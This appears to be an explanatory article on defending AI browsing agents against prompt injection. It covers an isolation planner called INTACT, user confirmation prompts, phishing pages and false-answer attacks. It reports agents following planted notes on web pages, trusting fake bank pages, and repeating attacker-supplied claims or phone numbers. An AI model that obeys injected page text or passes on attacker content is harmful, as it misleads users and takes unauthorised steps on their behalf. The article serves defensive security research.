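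In Iqbal's demonstration, a page comparing insurance quotes included a planted note telling AI assistants to open a different quote from the one the user requested. A conventional agent that read the whole page at once followed the note. INTACT read it too, but the note contained nothing to click and could not affect INTACT's decision about any other element.

Iqbal tested both kinds of planning on 1,091 real pages, each with one added attack. The model was told to obey injected instructions, so the test measured how well the limits worked when the model did not resist. With conventional planning, the attack succeeded on 73.1% of pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of pages led to a harmful step in the plan, and each of these steps would have needed the user's approval. Most of them involved the attacker's own buttons and form fields, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a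 form.

INTACT seems to reduce usefulness only slightly, but this is uncertain. A language model classified the plan as unsuitable because of isolation on 3.7% of harmless tasks, but it gave no clear verdict on about a third of INTACT's plans, and nobody carried the plans out. INTACT's plans also left out about 30% of the steps in the conventional plans, though some of these only dismissed cookie notices. INTACT cannot compare values across elements, which should make it hard to pick the cheapest of several products.

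Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional method. Iqbal estimates that running more calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds. The median cost was just under half a cent per task.

INTACT also assumes that the website itself is legitimate. On a phishing page, the attacker owns the form and the login button, so typing a password there breaks none of INTACT's rules. The system could limit the damage from a malicious advertisement on a real bank's website, but it would not stop an agent from logging in to a fake bank's website.

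### Asking the user to confirm

Many of these designs leave difficult decisions to the user. This is reasonable if requests are rare and the user can tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore security warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful.

INTACT would have asked for permission in 112 of the 1,091 harmless tasks, or about one in ten. About half of these requests concerned cookie dialogs, and another 22 arose because the system mistook one of the site's own domains for a third party's. If one task in a thousand involved an attack like those in Iqbal's test, users would see roughly 800 unnecessary requests for each request caused by an attack. Users who get used to approving cookie dialogs may well approve an attacker's "Continue" button too.

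The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a study on reducing this burden by predicting which permissions a user would grant. Users would see fewer prompts, but the protection would again depend on a model's judgement.

Confirmation works poorly if the user relies on the agent's description of the page. In Guardio's Wells Fargo test, the user still had to provide the login details, but Comet had already treated the email and the page as genuine, so the user had no reason to check the sender's address or the domain.

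### False answers

Limits on an agent's actions help much less when the attacker only wants it to give a false answer. An agent asked which of two products is safer may read the page and repeat the attacker's claim without sending or changing anything. In the adaptive test by Chen and colleagues, this kind of attack was also the easier one, especially against the strongest agents.

CaMeL's designers accept that it can't prevent an email from distorting its own summary. INTACT's results don't show whether it can prevent this kind of distortion, because every task in Iqbal's test ended with an action on the page.

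An agent may give a false answer without an injected instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a phishing page that presents the attacker's phone number as that of the user's bank. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent but keep the number in its chat history, and could then repeat it when the user later asks for the bank's number. The researchers did not carry out this attack in full, but they found that some of the agents combined information from different websites in later answers.

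One defence of these limits is that a false answer usually does less immediate damage than an unauthorised payment, and the user can still check it. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, detectors largely failed to catch false statements about a product's price, because such statements contain no instruction to flag. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend recording where each piece of information came from, which could let an agent show the source next to its answer. Neither they nor Iqbal tested whether users would notice that a bank's phone number had come from the wrong website.
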